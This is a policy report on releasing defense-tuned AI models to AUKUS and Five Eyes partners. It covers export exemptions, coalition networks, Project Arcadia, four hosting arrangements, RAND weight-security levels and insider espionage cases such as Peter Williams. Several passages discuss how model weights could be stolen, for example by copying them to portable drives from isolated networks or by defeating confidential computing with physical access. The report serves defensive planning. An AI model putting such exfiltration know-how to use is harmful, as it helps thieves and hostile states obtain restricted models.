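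More companies are registered on the American side, but nobody outside the State Department seems to know how many more. A British minister told Parliament in May 2025 that the department does not tell Britain how many companies are registered, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2025). Airforce Technology suggested the number could be in the thousands.

All these figures count organizations, so a shipbuilder with thousands of employees counts the same as a two-person consultancy. The list also leaves out most national departments, because they no longer need to be on it. The British and Australian defense ministries and armed forces alone employ well over 200,000 people, so hundreds of thousands of people work for organizations that could lawfully receive an item under the exemption. These people do not necessarily hold clearances, since an organization's place on the list does not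 clear its staff.

Very few of those people would use any particular model. The AUKUS trials give a rough idea of scale. Just over 70 people took part in the 2023 drone trial, and just over 200 took part in a large maritime exercise in late 2025 that tested around 30 systems. If Australia gave a defense-tuned model to one prime contractor and two subcontractors, with 50 accounts at each, the model would have 150 users.

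For hosted access, the risk depends mainly on the number of accounts. If the ally holds the weights, the people who can copy the file matter more, and they may be a few system administrators who never query the model. Multiplying a per-person risk by the whole defense workforce would badly overstate the danger, and counting only the analysts would miss the administrators.

### Canada and New Zealand

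Canada has its own exemptions, in section 126.5, which rest on a different part of the arms-export law and do not depend on a list of authorized users. A commenter asked the State Department to bring Canada into the AUKUS framework, or at least give the two sets of exemptions the same wording. The department declined to do either, noting that Congress had created the AUKUS exemption only for Britain and Australia. Canadian requests do qualify for faster licensing, with a limit of 30 days where a government-to-government agreement is involved and 45 days otherwise.

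New Zealand has neither the exemption nor the faster licensing. In September 2024 the AUKUS ministers said they were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about joining individual Pillar II projects. Joining a project would not give a country the exemption.

A British company that received a model under the exemption could not pass it to the Canadian or New Zealand military without separate American authorization. One commenter proposed a standing license for passing unclassified items from AUKUS countries to NATO and Five Eyes partners, but the State Department declined. If Washington releases a defense-tuned model through AUKUS alone, it should expect British and Australian officers in some headquarters to have a model that the Canadians and New Zealanders working with them cannot use, which could cause trouble in a joint operation.

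A broader reform may eventually give New Zealand some relief. In November 2026 the State Department previewed a general license that would pre-approve certain transfers to its most trusted allies. On December 3 a senior State official, Fleet White, said he expected the first such licenses to start the following month, according to The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026). White was speaking about South Korea and described routinely traded items of low sensitivity. Even if New Zealand is included, a model with reduced refusals is unlikely to count as such an item.

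### Is the exemption suitable for model weights?

The best argument for the exemption comes from the 2023 trial. Engineers who retrain a model while the drone is in the air can't stop to apply for a license for each new version. A long-term licensing agreement can avoid this by covering a series of exchanges, but whoever drafts it has to foresee the exchanges and name the companies. Under the exemption, a project can add an authorized subcontractor the same day.

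The Australian Department of Defence's *Industry engagement* also credits the change with lower costs and "hundreds of millions of dollars’ worth of defence trade". Some of that trade would presumably have happened under licenses anyway.

The time saved on the first release of a defense-tuned model would be small. State averaged less than three weeks on requests that the excluded list had kept out of the exemption, and getting agreement from the developer and the White House could easily take longer. The benefit would come later, when contractors needed updates or wanted to bring in another company.

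The channel's convenience also worries people who think the smallest companies are the easiest to steal from, and hackers have already stolen defense data from an Australian subcontractor. A commenter asked the State Department whether enrollment included audits, certifications or supply chain reviews. The department replied that enrollment was a vetting process between governments and pointed to other guidance. When another commenter called for common cybersecurity standards across the three countries, the department said this was outside the rule's scope.

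Supporters can fairly answer that a license does not secure a company's network either, and that every authorized user has passed checks by two governments. That works for most of the arms trade, where a stolen drawing usually gives away one component that the thief still has to build. But stolen weights are a finished product, so security that is adequate for a small parts supplier may be far too low for a company holding a model.

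Onward transfer is harder to defend. With 700 authorized users there are about 245,000 possible pairs, and any pair can exchange an eligible item without telling the State Department beforehand. The department declined a request to announce when it removes a company from the list, and told exporters to check the list themselves. A prime contractor that checked its subcontractor in March and sent it an updated model in June without checking again could be sending the model to a company that had lost its approval.

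AIA (2024), an American trade association for aerospace companies, objected that the draft exemption kept the "see-through rule", under which American controls still apply to American content built into a foreign product. For model weights, the rule is useful protection because it should keep retrained versions under the same limits as the original. But it also gives Australia a reason to build on a model it can change and share freely, such as one from an Australian developer.

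Washington could license an export of weights instead of allowing it under the exemption or refusing it. State confirmed that an exporter may apply for a license even when the exemption is available. A license could name each subcontractor and set conditions on copying, which the exemption does not do. Licensing would take longer, because State now reserves faster licensing for exports that no exemption covers. The ordinary review period is 60 days, and State has proposed cutting it to 50.

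## Choosing where the model runs

A license determines whether an ally may have a model but leaves open whose computers it runs on and which network carries the ally's prompts to it. Those choices determine who can copy the weights, who can read the prompts and whether anyone can turn the model off. The United States and its allies are partway through replacing the networks they share, and no public source describes the new ones carrying an AI model.

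### Coalition networks

A coalition network is a classified computer network that several allied countries share. The US military has usually built a new one for each group of allies, often for a single operation. AFCEA's *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking* (2026) quotes Jason Martin, who runs acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network operator, calling these networks "digital islands". His colleague David Courter complained of 11 separate Secret-level American networks on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, along with five versions of one coalition network.

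These older networks are secured mainly by controlling who may log on. Once users have logged on, there are much weaker controls on which files they can open. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer who sold secrets to Russia, had access to a shared network through his job.

The Pentagon calls a network of this kind a mission partner environment. It has many of them and wants to merge them into fewer networks that protect each piece of data separately. Every file would carry tags listing its classification and the nationalities allowed to see it. The network would check those tags against the user's identity at each request, so a British officer and an American officer could search the same store and get different results.

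This has been slow to arrive. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) found that the Pentagon was still sharing classified information with allies through many separate networks. The Pentagon had no standard for tagging data on the new networks, so a file that Australia but not South Korea could see might carry different tags in different places. The inspector general also warned that the technology was moving faster than the policy, and that the new approach might not comply with existing rules on sharing with foreigners. In March 2025, officials approved a method for assessing the risks. They also agreed to write the missing standard.

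DISA now runs the effort. In *STATEMENT FOR THE RECORD*, its director, Stanton (2026), told a Senate subcommittee that the first live version of the agency's Coalition Information Environment would be ready by January 2027. It will handle information up to Secret and provide an "on ramp to the Five Eyes". At the conference where Martin spoke, Stanton argued that nobody can know in advance who will fight in the next coalition, so the network must let commanders add or drop members as politics changes. A partner that reached a model through such a network could lose access to the model if it were dropped from the network.

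The Secret limit rules out much intelligence work, so an ally that wanted to use Claude Gov on top secret material would need a different network. Intelligence agencies have their own arrangements. For example, Janes reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had set up a data-sharing program with Five Eyes members.

The tags also have to work for a model that reads files on a user's behalf. If the model searches with its own broad permissions, a report marked NOFORN could shape an answer that an Australian reads. It is better to filter the files by the user's nationality before the model reads them. Labeling the answer afterward works poorly because, if even one of ten reports the model read is NOFORN, the cautious label for the answer is NOFORN, and the Australian who asked can't see it. Filtering works only if the tags are accurate and consistent, so the missing standard is a practical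 obstacle to putting any model on these networks. Filtering also doesn't remove material the model learned in training.

### Project Arcadia

Project Arcadia is a program to give the five countries' militaries a shared digital system for data and AI. The Pentagon promoted it at the Combined Digital Leadership Summit, a twice-yearly meeting of the five defense departments' technology chiefs, which ended in Washington in May 2026. The US Department of War's *FORGING THE DIGITAL BATTLESPACE* (2026) announced a "binding commitment" to use Arcadia as the infrastructure for "operationalizing Artificial Intelligence" and managing the data commanders rely on. The aim is a common operating picture, a shared, current view of where forces are and what is happening. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, called Arcadia "the digital backbone of our coalition" in the US Department of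 War's *Partner Nations Hammer Out Foundation for Digital Transformation at Leadership Summit*.

The fullest account of Arcadia comes from four internal documents that the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) released in August 2026 under the country's freedom of information law, with large parts blacked out. In an April 9 briefing, officials described Arcadia as the "next-generation digital information sharing environment" for the Five Eyes. It will run in the cloud and replace an older system whose name they withheld. Its intended users include fighting forces, scientists, and logistics and intelligence staff. An April 8 briefing presented it as a federation, in which each country keeps its own platforms and connects them through common standards "without loss of national control".

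The five countries were to fund and govern Arcadia through a memorandum of understanding with a cost ceiling and a joint program office. The officials wrote that New Zealand would be "effectively cut off from future FVEY [Five Eyes] information exchange" if it did not commit, and that it risked becoming a "lower trust, lower influence partner". New Zealand appears to have signed the memorandum in May, according to News Wire's *NZ warned it would be cut off from Five Eyes without Arcadia* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. The Defence Force had not confirmed the date.

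New Zealand's contribution is still small. Officials listed NZ$3.3 million in capital spending among the current costs, said they did not yet know how later costs would be spread, and planned a budget request for December 2026. iTnews' *Defence quiet on Australia's role in Five Eyes AI program Arcadia* put New Zealand's build at six years. The plan in the released documents has phases from 2027 to 2030 and from 2031 to 2033, and most of its entries concern the Defence Force's own systems, including the retirement of old ones. New Zealand therefore seems to need much of the six years to modernize its own computers enough to connect them. The defense minister's office described Arcadia as part of the country's digital modernization spending for 2025 to 2028, according to The Spinoff's *NZ joins Project Arcadia to help US with AI warfare* (2026).

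**Models or only data.** Public sources describe Arcadia as carrying data for AI to use. None describes it as carrying AI models or names Claude, GPT or any other product. The closest evidence is on New Zealand's side of the connection, where the Defence Force plans an "AI Broker / Gateway" inside its own platforms at several levels of classification, and an exchange for data and AI services. A broker of this kind passes a user's request to a model, wherever that model runs, so New Zealand could use it to connect to an American model if one were offered. The documents do not mention an offer, though the heavy redactions could conceal one. A Defence Force spokesman told the Otago Daily Times that New Zealand would play "a full role" but declined to say which tools it would use.

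Australia has said even less. It took over as host of the summit, and the next meeting is scheduled for Sydney in November 2026, but iTnews reported in October that the Australian defense department was saying little about its role. An Australian official weighing a model release would have to ask colleagues for information that New Zealand has published on its website.

Paul Buchanan, a security analyst in New Zealand and former consultant to US intelligence, thinks the Pentagon oversold Arcadia. In the Otago Daily Times' *DoW AI war project info ‘delusional’*, he called it "the latest reinvention of the wheel known as interoperability", now with AI added, and said the hyperbole was "completely out of proportion". Robert Patman, a professor of international relations at the University of Otago, feared that Arcadia would enlist partners in an American effort to dominate at a time when the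 Trump administration was not acting like an ally.

Buchanan spoke in May, before the briefings were released, and they only partly support him. They show an ordinary shared-services project with committees, cost ceilings and a program office, far from "information dominance". But officials who expect to be cut off without it do not consider it insignificant. Their warning also deserves some skepticism, because it came from the command that would run New Zealand's share of the project and needed money for it. For a decision about a defense-tuned model, Arcadia is best treated as a possible future route for prompts and answers, and it is too early to plan a release around it.

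### Australia's top-secret cloud

Australia is building a cloud to handle top secret material for its ten intelligence agencies. Andrew Shearer, then its intelligence chief, disclosed the project in December 2023 and said the designers had intended it from the start to work with the American and British equivalents. According to Breaking Defense's *Australia developing ‘top secret’ intelligence cloud*, the designers had also learned from the two allies' problems.

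The United States was the first of the Five Eyes to have such a cloud. The Strategist's *Top secret cloud and AI loomerism* dates it to a 2013 contract between the CIA and Amazon Web Services, reportedly worth $600 million over ten years. In July 2024 the Australian government also chose Amazon, for at least A$2 billion over a decade. Since Claude Gov also runs on Amazon's infrastructure, moving it to the Australian cloud might take less engineering than moving it to most other places. The drawback is dependence on one American supplier, which is subject to American law wherever its data centers are.

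Interoperable clouds can exchange files and recognize each other's users, but interoperability does not give Australia the right to run an American model. It also doesn't determine whether the weights would be stored in Virginia or in Australia.

Shearer also said he has to be able to look the prime minister in the eye and say he understands the data and method behind an assessment. That would be hard if an American operator could replace the model overnight with a version that behaved differently. An ally that uses a model on someone else's machines should therefore ask for advance notice of changes and a period in which the old version stays available.

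New Zealand has gone further toward keeping its secret data in the country. When it planned a secure government data center in West Auckland, it ruled out both offshore hosting and a site with foreign owners, according to Scoop's *Formerly secret spy data centre to open soon in West Auckland*. The center could host an American model, but sending New Zealand's prompts to a data center in the United States would defeat the purpose of building it.

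### Four hosting arrangements

The supplier is most concerned about the model's weights, and the ally about its own prompts. The table compares four arrangements on these two concerns and on what happens when the connection to the United States fails.

| Arrangement | Who can copy the weights | Who sees the prompts | Without a link to the US | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from the United States | The American operator's administrators | The American operator, unless the design prevents it | Stops at once | The American operator, at once |
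| US-run enclave in the partner's country | American administrators on site; anyone who gets past the guards | American administrators, and the partner if it shares the logs | Keeps working, without updates | American staff; the partner can cut the power |
| Partner-run servers with encrypted weights | Nobody at the partner, if the hardware protection holds | The partner | Works until the key expires | Whoever issues the keys, after a delay; the partner |
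| Weights handed over outright | The partner's administrators and anyone who breaks in | The partner | Keeps working | Only the partner |

**Hosted access from the United States.** The partner's staff send questions over a secure link to an American data center, which returns the answers. This creates no new copy of the weights, and an operator who notices a stolen login can block it within minutes. But a cut undersea cable, an outage or an order like Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's in June would cut off the partner's access.

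Encrypting prompts in transit does not hide them from the operator, because the model has to process them in readable form. The legal position is less settled. In another release, from April, the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) said it had "complete control" over what its own battle management system passes to American systems. When its personnel create information on a partner's system, however, international agreements specific to the activity apply, and its lawyers write national restrictions for each one. A prompt typed into an American-hosted model would be such information, so New Zealand would need an agreement covering who may read its prompts, how long the operator keeps them and whether anyone may train on them.

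Hosted services usually fail because of poor credential management. When Chinese hackers got into US officials' Microsoft email in 2023, they used a signing key that the company should have retired years earlier. In its 2024 report, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. A partner cannot fix such errors at its supplier, and may not learn of them until its prompts have been stolen.

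In a **US-run enclave**, Americans run the model on their own locked-down servers inside the partner's country, perhaps at a shared base or in a sealed part of the partner's data center. The model keeps working if a cable to the United States is lost, as long as the local network and staff are still there. DISA has a similar aim for its coalition network, which will have separate enterprise, core and theater layers so that some of it keeps working during a disruption (Smith, 2026, *DISA to Develop Coalition Data-Sharing Capability Under New MPE Strategy*).

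When this arrangement fails, the cause tends to be divided responsibility. The Americans may assume that the host is monitoring the building, while the host may assume that the Americans are monitoring the machine. New Zealand's Inspector-General found something like this when a foreign partner's system ran for seven years inside a GCSB building without an audit. A simple remedy would be for each government to name one person who must review the logs every month. The partner also needs its own copy of the logs, because without one it cannot tell whether American administrators are reading its prompts.

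**Partner-run servers with encrypted weights.** The partner owns and operates the machines, but the weights arrive encrypted. When a server starts, its processors measure the software they are running and send a signed report to a key server that the developer or a US agency controls. If the report matches an approved setup, the key server releases a key, which the processors use to decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the partner's administrators cannot read. Engineers call this confidential computing.

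In principle, it gives both sides what they want, because the prompts never leave the partner and the partner never holds a readable copy of the weights. The partner should still inspect the approved software, since the supplier wrote it and could have designed it to send information back.

The main thing to negotiate is how long the key lasts, because a longer-lasting key makes the model more dependable at sea but slows the withdrawal of permission. Suppose a warship goes 60 days without a secure link to the key server. A key that expires after 7 days would leave it without the model for most of the voyage, so the partner would ask for at least 60. But if Washington withdrew its permission the day after the ship sailed, the crew could keep using the model for another 59 days. Australian officials who fear a "kill switch" in American equipment would see a short-lived key as one.

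Confidential computing is weak against an attacker who has physical access to the server. In this arrangement, the partner would have that access, and so would a spy on its data center staff. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that such an attacker could defeat the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. It also showed that this failure undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The manufacturers had built these features mainly to resist malicious software and treated physical attacks as outside their scope. Encrypted weights are good protection against a careless administrator or a remote thief, but guards and vetting still matter more than encryption against an insider working for a foreign state.

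**Handing over the weights outright** gives the partner a readable file that it can run or retrain anywhere, including on a submarine or in a bunker, as it already can with Llama. For a defense-tuned model, the supplier would rely entirely on the partner's security and promises, with no technical means of enforcing either. A theft could also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

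### How secure the weights need to be

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed the best-known yardstick in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** skilled individuals looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** criminal groups and insiders
- **SL4:** ordinary operations by the most capable states
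- **SL5:** those states' top-priority operations

RAND envisioned an SL4 attack as the work of about 100 people for a year with a budget of up to $10 million, and an SL5 attack as the work of about 1,000 people over several years with up to $1 billion. It judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would require help from governments.

Any foreign intelligence service that went after a defense-tuned model would be at least an SL4 attacker. RAND's first recommendations were to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Hosted access is compatible with both recommendations, but giving a partner the weights conflicts with them, however good the partner's security is.

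Developers have since applied their own standards rather than RAND's. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4, including by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, such limits give defenders time to notice a theft. The company said that its standard was not designed to stop the best-resourced state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Its defenses have probably improved since then, but the statement is a reason to compare Australia's security with the protection that the same weights have in the United States, rather than to demand SL5.

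A separate group of specialists, the SL5 Task Force, has been drafting detailed requirements for the top level. No partner government is publicly known to have had its facilities rated against RAND's levels, so a claim that an ally's data center "meets SL4" would need a named assessor and a date.

RAND's security levels are dated in one important respect. RAND measured attackers largely by how many skilled people they could employ and for how long. If models can do much of the work, as Mythos Preview did in the British tests against an undefended network, a smaller group may be able to mount what RAND counted as a state's operation. A facility that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore not meet it now. Defenders have the same tools, so the change also helps them. Assessors should still test the facility against attackers who use current AI, and repeat the assessment when much stronger models appear.

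The right arrangement depends on the job. For analysts at desks in London, Ottawa or Canberra, hosted access is the safest way to start. If they could not tolerate losing access when a cable fails, the next step is an enclave inside the partner's own top-secret cloud. Both arrangements keep readable weights under the control of American administrators. This reduces the partner's privacy, so it may have to keep its most sensitive questions off the system. Forces at sea or at remote bases need a model that works without a link. A sensible choice is a smaller or older model with encrypted weights, whose theft would do less damage. Outright transfer makes sense only for a model whose theft the supplier could tolerate.

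## Spies and leakers inside the partners' services

Every hosting arrangement leaves someone with enough access to steal either the weights or the users' prompts. All four partners have caught insiders taking secrets. In most known cases they took documents, or information about people and places. Only two people took working software, and only one of them, Peter Williams, sold it. His case is the closest known one to the theft of a restricted model, although he stole from an American company and had left the Australian government years earlier.

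| Person | Post held | What they took | For whom | How long | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Delisle, Canada | Naval intelligence officer | Shared Five Eyes intelligence | Russia | 2007 to 2012 | FBI tip to Canadian police | 20 years |
| Cameron Ortis, Canada | Head of the federal police's intelligence center | Operational secrets | People under investigation | 2015 | Emails on a suspect's laptop | 14 years |
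| Daniel Khalife, Britain | Army signals soldier | Soldiers' names and other military information | Iran | 2019 to 2022 | His own calls to British intelligence | 14 years 3 months |
| David Ballantyne Smith, Britain | Guard at the Berlin embassy | Embassy documents and staff details | Russia | At least nine months, to August 2021 | Undercover operation | 13 years 2 months |
| Hasaan Arshad, Britain | Student on placement at GCHQ | Top-secret software and data | Nobody, so far as is known | Copied in a day in 2022, kept for a month | No known public account | 7 years 6 months, including unrelated offenses |
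| Jean-Philippe Wispelaere, Australia | Former defense intelligence analyst | Hundreds of classified documents, many of them American | Any foreign buyer | January to May 1999 | Undercover FBI operation | 15 years, in the US |
| David McBride, Australia | Army lawyer | 235 documents | Journalists | Copied in 2014 and 2015 | Police search in 2018 | 5 years 8 months |
| Kira and Igor Korolev, Australia | Army private and her husband, a laborer | Defense material (alleged) | Russia (alleged) | 2023 (alleged) | No known public account | Charged; no known verdict |
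| Unnamed soldier, New Zealand | Soldier at Linton camp | Base maps, passwords and security assessments | A supposed foreign agent | 2019 | Police monitoring of far-right groups | 2 years' military detention |
| Peter Williams, Australia | General manager at a US contractor | Eight exploit components | Russian broker | 2022 to 2025 | Stolen code in a foreign broker's hands | 7 years 3 months, in the US |

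### Peter Williams and the hacking tools

Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant looks for flaws unknown to the manufacturers in phones, browsers and other software, and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the tools he stole were for sale only to the US government and select allies. A restricted AI model is likewise protected mainly by limiting who its customers are.

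He had spent years in allied intelligence before joining the industry. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court papers, describes his work at Australia's signals intelligence agency, now the ASD. In 2008 and 2009 he worked in a section that vetted products for the country's classified networks and added those it approved to a list shared across the Five Eyes. By 2016 he was working for a company that later became part of Trenchant. He moved to its Washington office on a visa in July 2023 and became general manager in October 2024.

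By then he had been stealing from Trenchant for more than two years. In April 2022 he opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. He signed a separate contract for each tool. The first brought $240,000, and one in December 2023 promised $2 million. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, and he collected about $1.3 million. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period, so a vetting officer looking for underpaid employees would have missed him, although his brother told the court that Williams felt under financial pressure.

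Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had "super user" access that let him see all the files and activity on it. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) explains that he copied the code onto a portable hard drive in the Washington and Sydney offices and moved it to his own computer. There he removed anything that pointed to him or the company, then sent the code to the broker.

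In October 2024, about 30 months after Williams first approached the Russians, the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person running it. The inquiry found no break-in, only that a former employee had gone online from an isolated device. In February 2025, Williams suspended a developer on suspicion of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. The company later fired the developer, who told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits.

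Meanwhile Williams kept selling, even though he knew that his buyer or the buyer's customers were passing the code on. He had recognized code he wrote and sold in the hands of a South Korean broker. In June 2025 he sold one more tool for $500,000, days before he met FBI agents on July 2 to discuss the thefts. He told them that the most likely thief was someone with access to the network who had copied the code onto a drive or phone. On August 6 the agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

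Federal judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on February 24, 2026, less than the nine years prosecutors wanted. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* quotes her as saying that the theft "necessarily implicates national security" and that Williams had acknowledged harming the US and Australian intelligence communities.

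The best-known measure of the damage, a $35 million loss to the company, is less reliable than it looks. Williams accepted the figure in his plea agreement, but it began as his own estimate to the FBI of what just two of the eight tools were worth. In May the court ordered him to pay L3Harris and Trenchant $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, as Zero Day reported. These figures don't measure the harm to intelligence work, and the statements that describe that harm are sealed.

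There is little public evidence of what happened to the tools. A prosecutor said they would have let Russia get into millions of devices, which describes their capability rather than their actual use. The US Treasury went a little further, stating that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

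Williams is hard to classify as a partner insider. If the court papers number the tools in order of sale, he sold seven of the eight after moving to Washington to work for an American company. A US decision to keep the tools from Australian agencies would not have stopped him. But he made his career in Australian intelligence, and some of the copying took place in Sydney. The Nightly's article *Peter Williams* reported that the ASD would not say whether he still held a security clearance, so the public does not know which government was responsible for vetting him during the thefts. This matters because the AUKUS rules rely heavily on one country accepting another's vetting.

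Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, judged the episode "almost as serious as a leak directly from a Five Eyes agency". He still opposed shutting out private suppliers, because many agencies need exploits they can't develop themselves, and the NSA has good reason not to lend its best ones to the FBI, which may have to explain its methods in court. Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the case was "a big black eye" for Trenchant and raised doubts about trusting it with sensitive customers. CyberScoop noted in *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* that prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of any wrongdoing.

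### If Williams had stolen a model

The method would have worked on model weights, since those of a very large model would probably fit on one or two portable drives. Anthropic protects its weights partly by limiting how fast data can leave a network, but this doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in a bag. Encrypting the weights might have helped if the super user could not also get the key.

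The aftermath would have been worse if Williams had stolen a model, because nobody can make a stolen model useless by repairing a flaw. An exploit can stop working when the manufacturer repairs the flaw it uses, which is why Operation Zero paid Williams extra for updates and support, in one case $10,000 a month for at least three months. So once the theft of an exploit comes to light, its victims can tell the manufacturer about the flaw, although they lose their own use of it too.

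The theft of a model would also be harder to detect. Trenchant learned of its loss because the code reached a broker who was trying to make money from it. A foreign intelligence service that ran a stolen model in its own data center would have no reason to let anyone else see it. The Trenchant theft took 30 months to notice even though the code surfaced on the open market, so a quieter theft could easily go unnoticed until the model was no longer useful.

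Stolen weights, however, may be harder to sell than exploits were for Williams, who could look up prices. In September 2023 Operation Zero publicly offered up to $20 million for some phone exploits, and his $2 million contract followed within three months. No comparable public market for stolen weights is known, so an insider would have to find a buyer and might approach an undercover officer by mistake.

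Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could sell without government permission. Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, which carries at most ten years per count, and the lawyer said they would have brought more serious charges if they could have shown that he knew the tools would go to the Russian government. The weights of Claude Gov and Mythos are not known to be classified either, so someone who sold them through a broker could face a similar charge and sentence.

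### A student's copy of GCHQ software

Hasaan Arshad, a computer science student, was much more junior than Williams. In August 2022, near the end of a work placement at GCHQ, he took his work phone into a top-secret area, connected it to a workstation and copied software that his team was still developing. He transferred the software to a hard drive at home. Police arrested him the following month. He said he was curious and had wanted to keep working on the project.

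Prosecutors did not allege that he gave the software to anyone, but they told the court that he had thrown away many thousands of hours of work and put 17 colleagues at risk. An agency that finds a secret tool on a home computer has to assume that someone else may have copied it. The same would apply to model weights, where the loss would be the cost of training a frontier model. The supplier would then have to decide whether to treat the model as stolen without proof that anyone had copied it.

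In both software thefts, the thief used an ordinary storage device to take software from an isolated network. Delisle used a similar method, moving files from a secure terminal to a floppy disk and then to a thumb drive. Partners and suppliers should be wary of claims that an air gap is sufficient protection on its own.

### Documents for money, or for a cause

Delisle, a sub-lieutenant at a naval intelligence center in Halifax, did the most damage of those who passed on documents. He walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in July 2007 and offered his services. For the next four and a half years he delivered material roughly once a month, for about C$3,000 each time. Much of it belonged to Canada's allies. He had access to a network that the Five Eyes shared, and he told police that he had passed on American, British and Australian intelligence.

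The Wispelaere case shows how quickly an insider can betray a service. He resigned from Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation in January 1999, after only about six months there. Within days he went to a foreign embassy in Bangkok and offered to sell American documents. That government told the United States, and an FBI agent posing as a buyer paid him tens of thousands of dollars for hundreds of documents. The FBI arrested him when he flew to Washington that May.

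The New Zealand soldier also dealt with an undercover officer, who was posing as a foreign agent. The soldier belonged to a far-right group, and police had begun looking at such groups after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019. He wanted to defect, and offered the officer maps, passwords, access codes and an account of weaknesses at military bases. A court martial convicted him of attempted espionage in August 2025, nearly six years after the offer. It was the country's first conviction of a soldier for spying. The foreign state has never been publicly named.

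Smith, a guard at the British embassy in Berlin, collected documents and staff details there and wrote to a Russian military attaché. British officers then deceived him using a man posing as a Russian defector and a woman posing as a Russian intelligence officer. The prosecution said Smith hated his own country, and the judge concluded that Russia had also paid him. Guards don't need to see secret files for their work, but they have keys, and in a US-run enclave or a partner's data center they would be among the people nearest to the servers.

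Khalife is harder to classify. He joined the British army at 16, contacted Iran, and collected about £1,500 that its agents left for him in a London park. He sent Iran some real information, including the names of special forces soldiers, along with documents he had made up. He also contacted British intelligence twice, claiming he wanted to be a double agent. While he was in touch with Iran, the army sent him on an exercise to Fort Cavazos in Texas, where the Americans were relying on British vetting that had missed him. He later escaped from a London prison, and police caught him three days later.

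Ortis ran the intelligence center of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and had access to allied material. In 2015 he sent secrets to people whom the police and their partners were investigating. One was Vincent Ramos, who sold encrypted phones to criminals, and Ortis asked him for C$20,000. There is no evidence that anyone paid, and no one has shown that Ortis worked for a foreign state. He testified that a foreign agency had asked him to lure the targets onto an email service it could monitor, and that he could not reveal more. The jury did not believe him. His case shows that a model could leak to criminals, and that the person responsible may be too senior for colleagues to question.

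If proved, the case against Kira and Igor Korolev would show the easiest way to misuse hosted access. According to AAP's *Accused Russian spy case delayed for months*, police allege that Kira Korolev, then an army private, traveled to Russia in 2023 while on long-term leave without telling the authorities. From there, she allegedly coached her husband in Brisbane to log in to her official account, find particular information and send it to her private email. If the account had given access to a model instead of files, an outsider could have questioned the model under a legitimate user's name. Suspending accounts during long leave would be a simple safeguard.

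The couple, whom police charged in July 2024, were the first suspected operatives to face charges under espionage laws that Australia passed in 2018, the South China Morning Post reported. On June 29, 2026, police upgraded the charges from preparing for espionage to conspiring to commit it, according to *Espionage charges upgraded against alleged Russian spies* (Dougherty, 2026). A further hearing was due on August 3, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*В Австралии пройдет очередное судебное заседание по делу Королевых*, 2026). No verdict is publicly known.

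Australia brought another Russia-related case in August 2026, against a man with Russian and Australian citizenship. Police allege that he joined Ukraine's armed forces to get information about their activities, according to CNA's *Australia charges man over trying to inform Russia of Ukrainian military activities* (2026). In October he remained in custody while prosecutors were still examining his devices, according to The Queenslander's *Accused Russian spy faces court for first time* (2026). If the allegation is true, he was a spy inside Ukraine's forces, not Australia's, so his case is weak evidence about Australian agencies. In a more relevant case, military police charged a senior non-commissioned officer in Canadian military intelligence in December 2025 with passing secrets to a foreign entity.

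### McBride and disclosure on principle

David McBride gave classified documents about Australian special forces in Afghanistan to journalists at the ABC, the national broadcaster, which used them in 2017 to report on possible unlawful killings. An official inquiry later found credible evidence that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. McBride's own complaint, however, was that commanders were investigating soldiers too aggressively in order to protect themselves. He pleaded guilty after a court ruled out his main defense, that his duty to the public came before his orders.

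His case is much more relevant to what an ally might do with a model, and who would find out, than to whether Australia would protect it from Russia. An employee who thought a service was using a model unlawfully would probably take prompts, logs or the contract as evidence, because the weights would not prove the point. Such a leak could badly embarrass the American supplier without giving anyone a usable copy of the model.

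However, people do leak weights without being paid. In 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The leaker has never been publicly identified. Someone could leak a model just because they believe AI should be open to everyone, and a financial check would not detect that motive.

### Government staff and contractors

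Williams is the only person in the table who stole as an employee of a defense company, but this does not show that contractors are safer. Snowden also worked for contractors. A company that catches a thief may prefer to fire him quietly, and a prosecution for stealing trade secrets does not appear in a count of spies.

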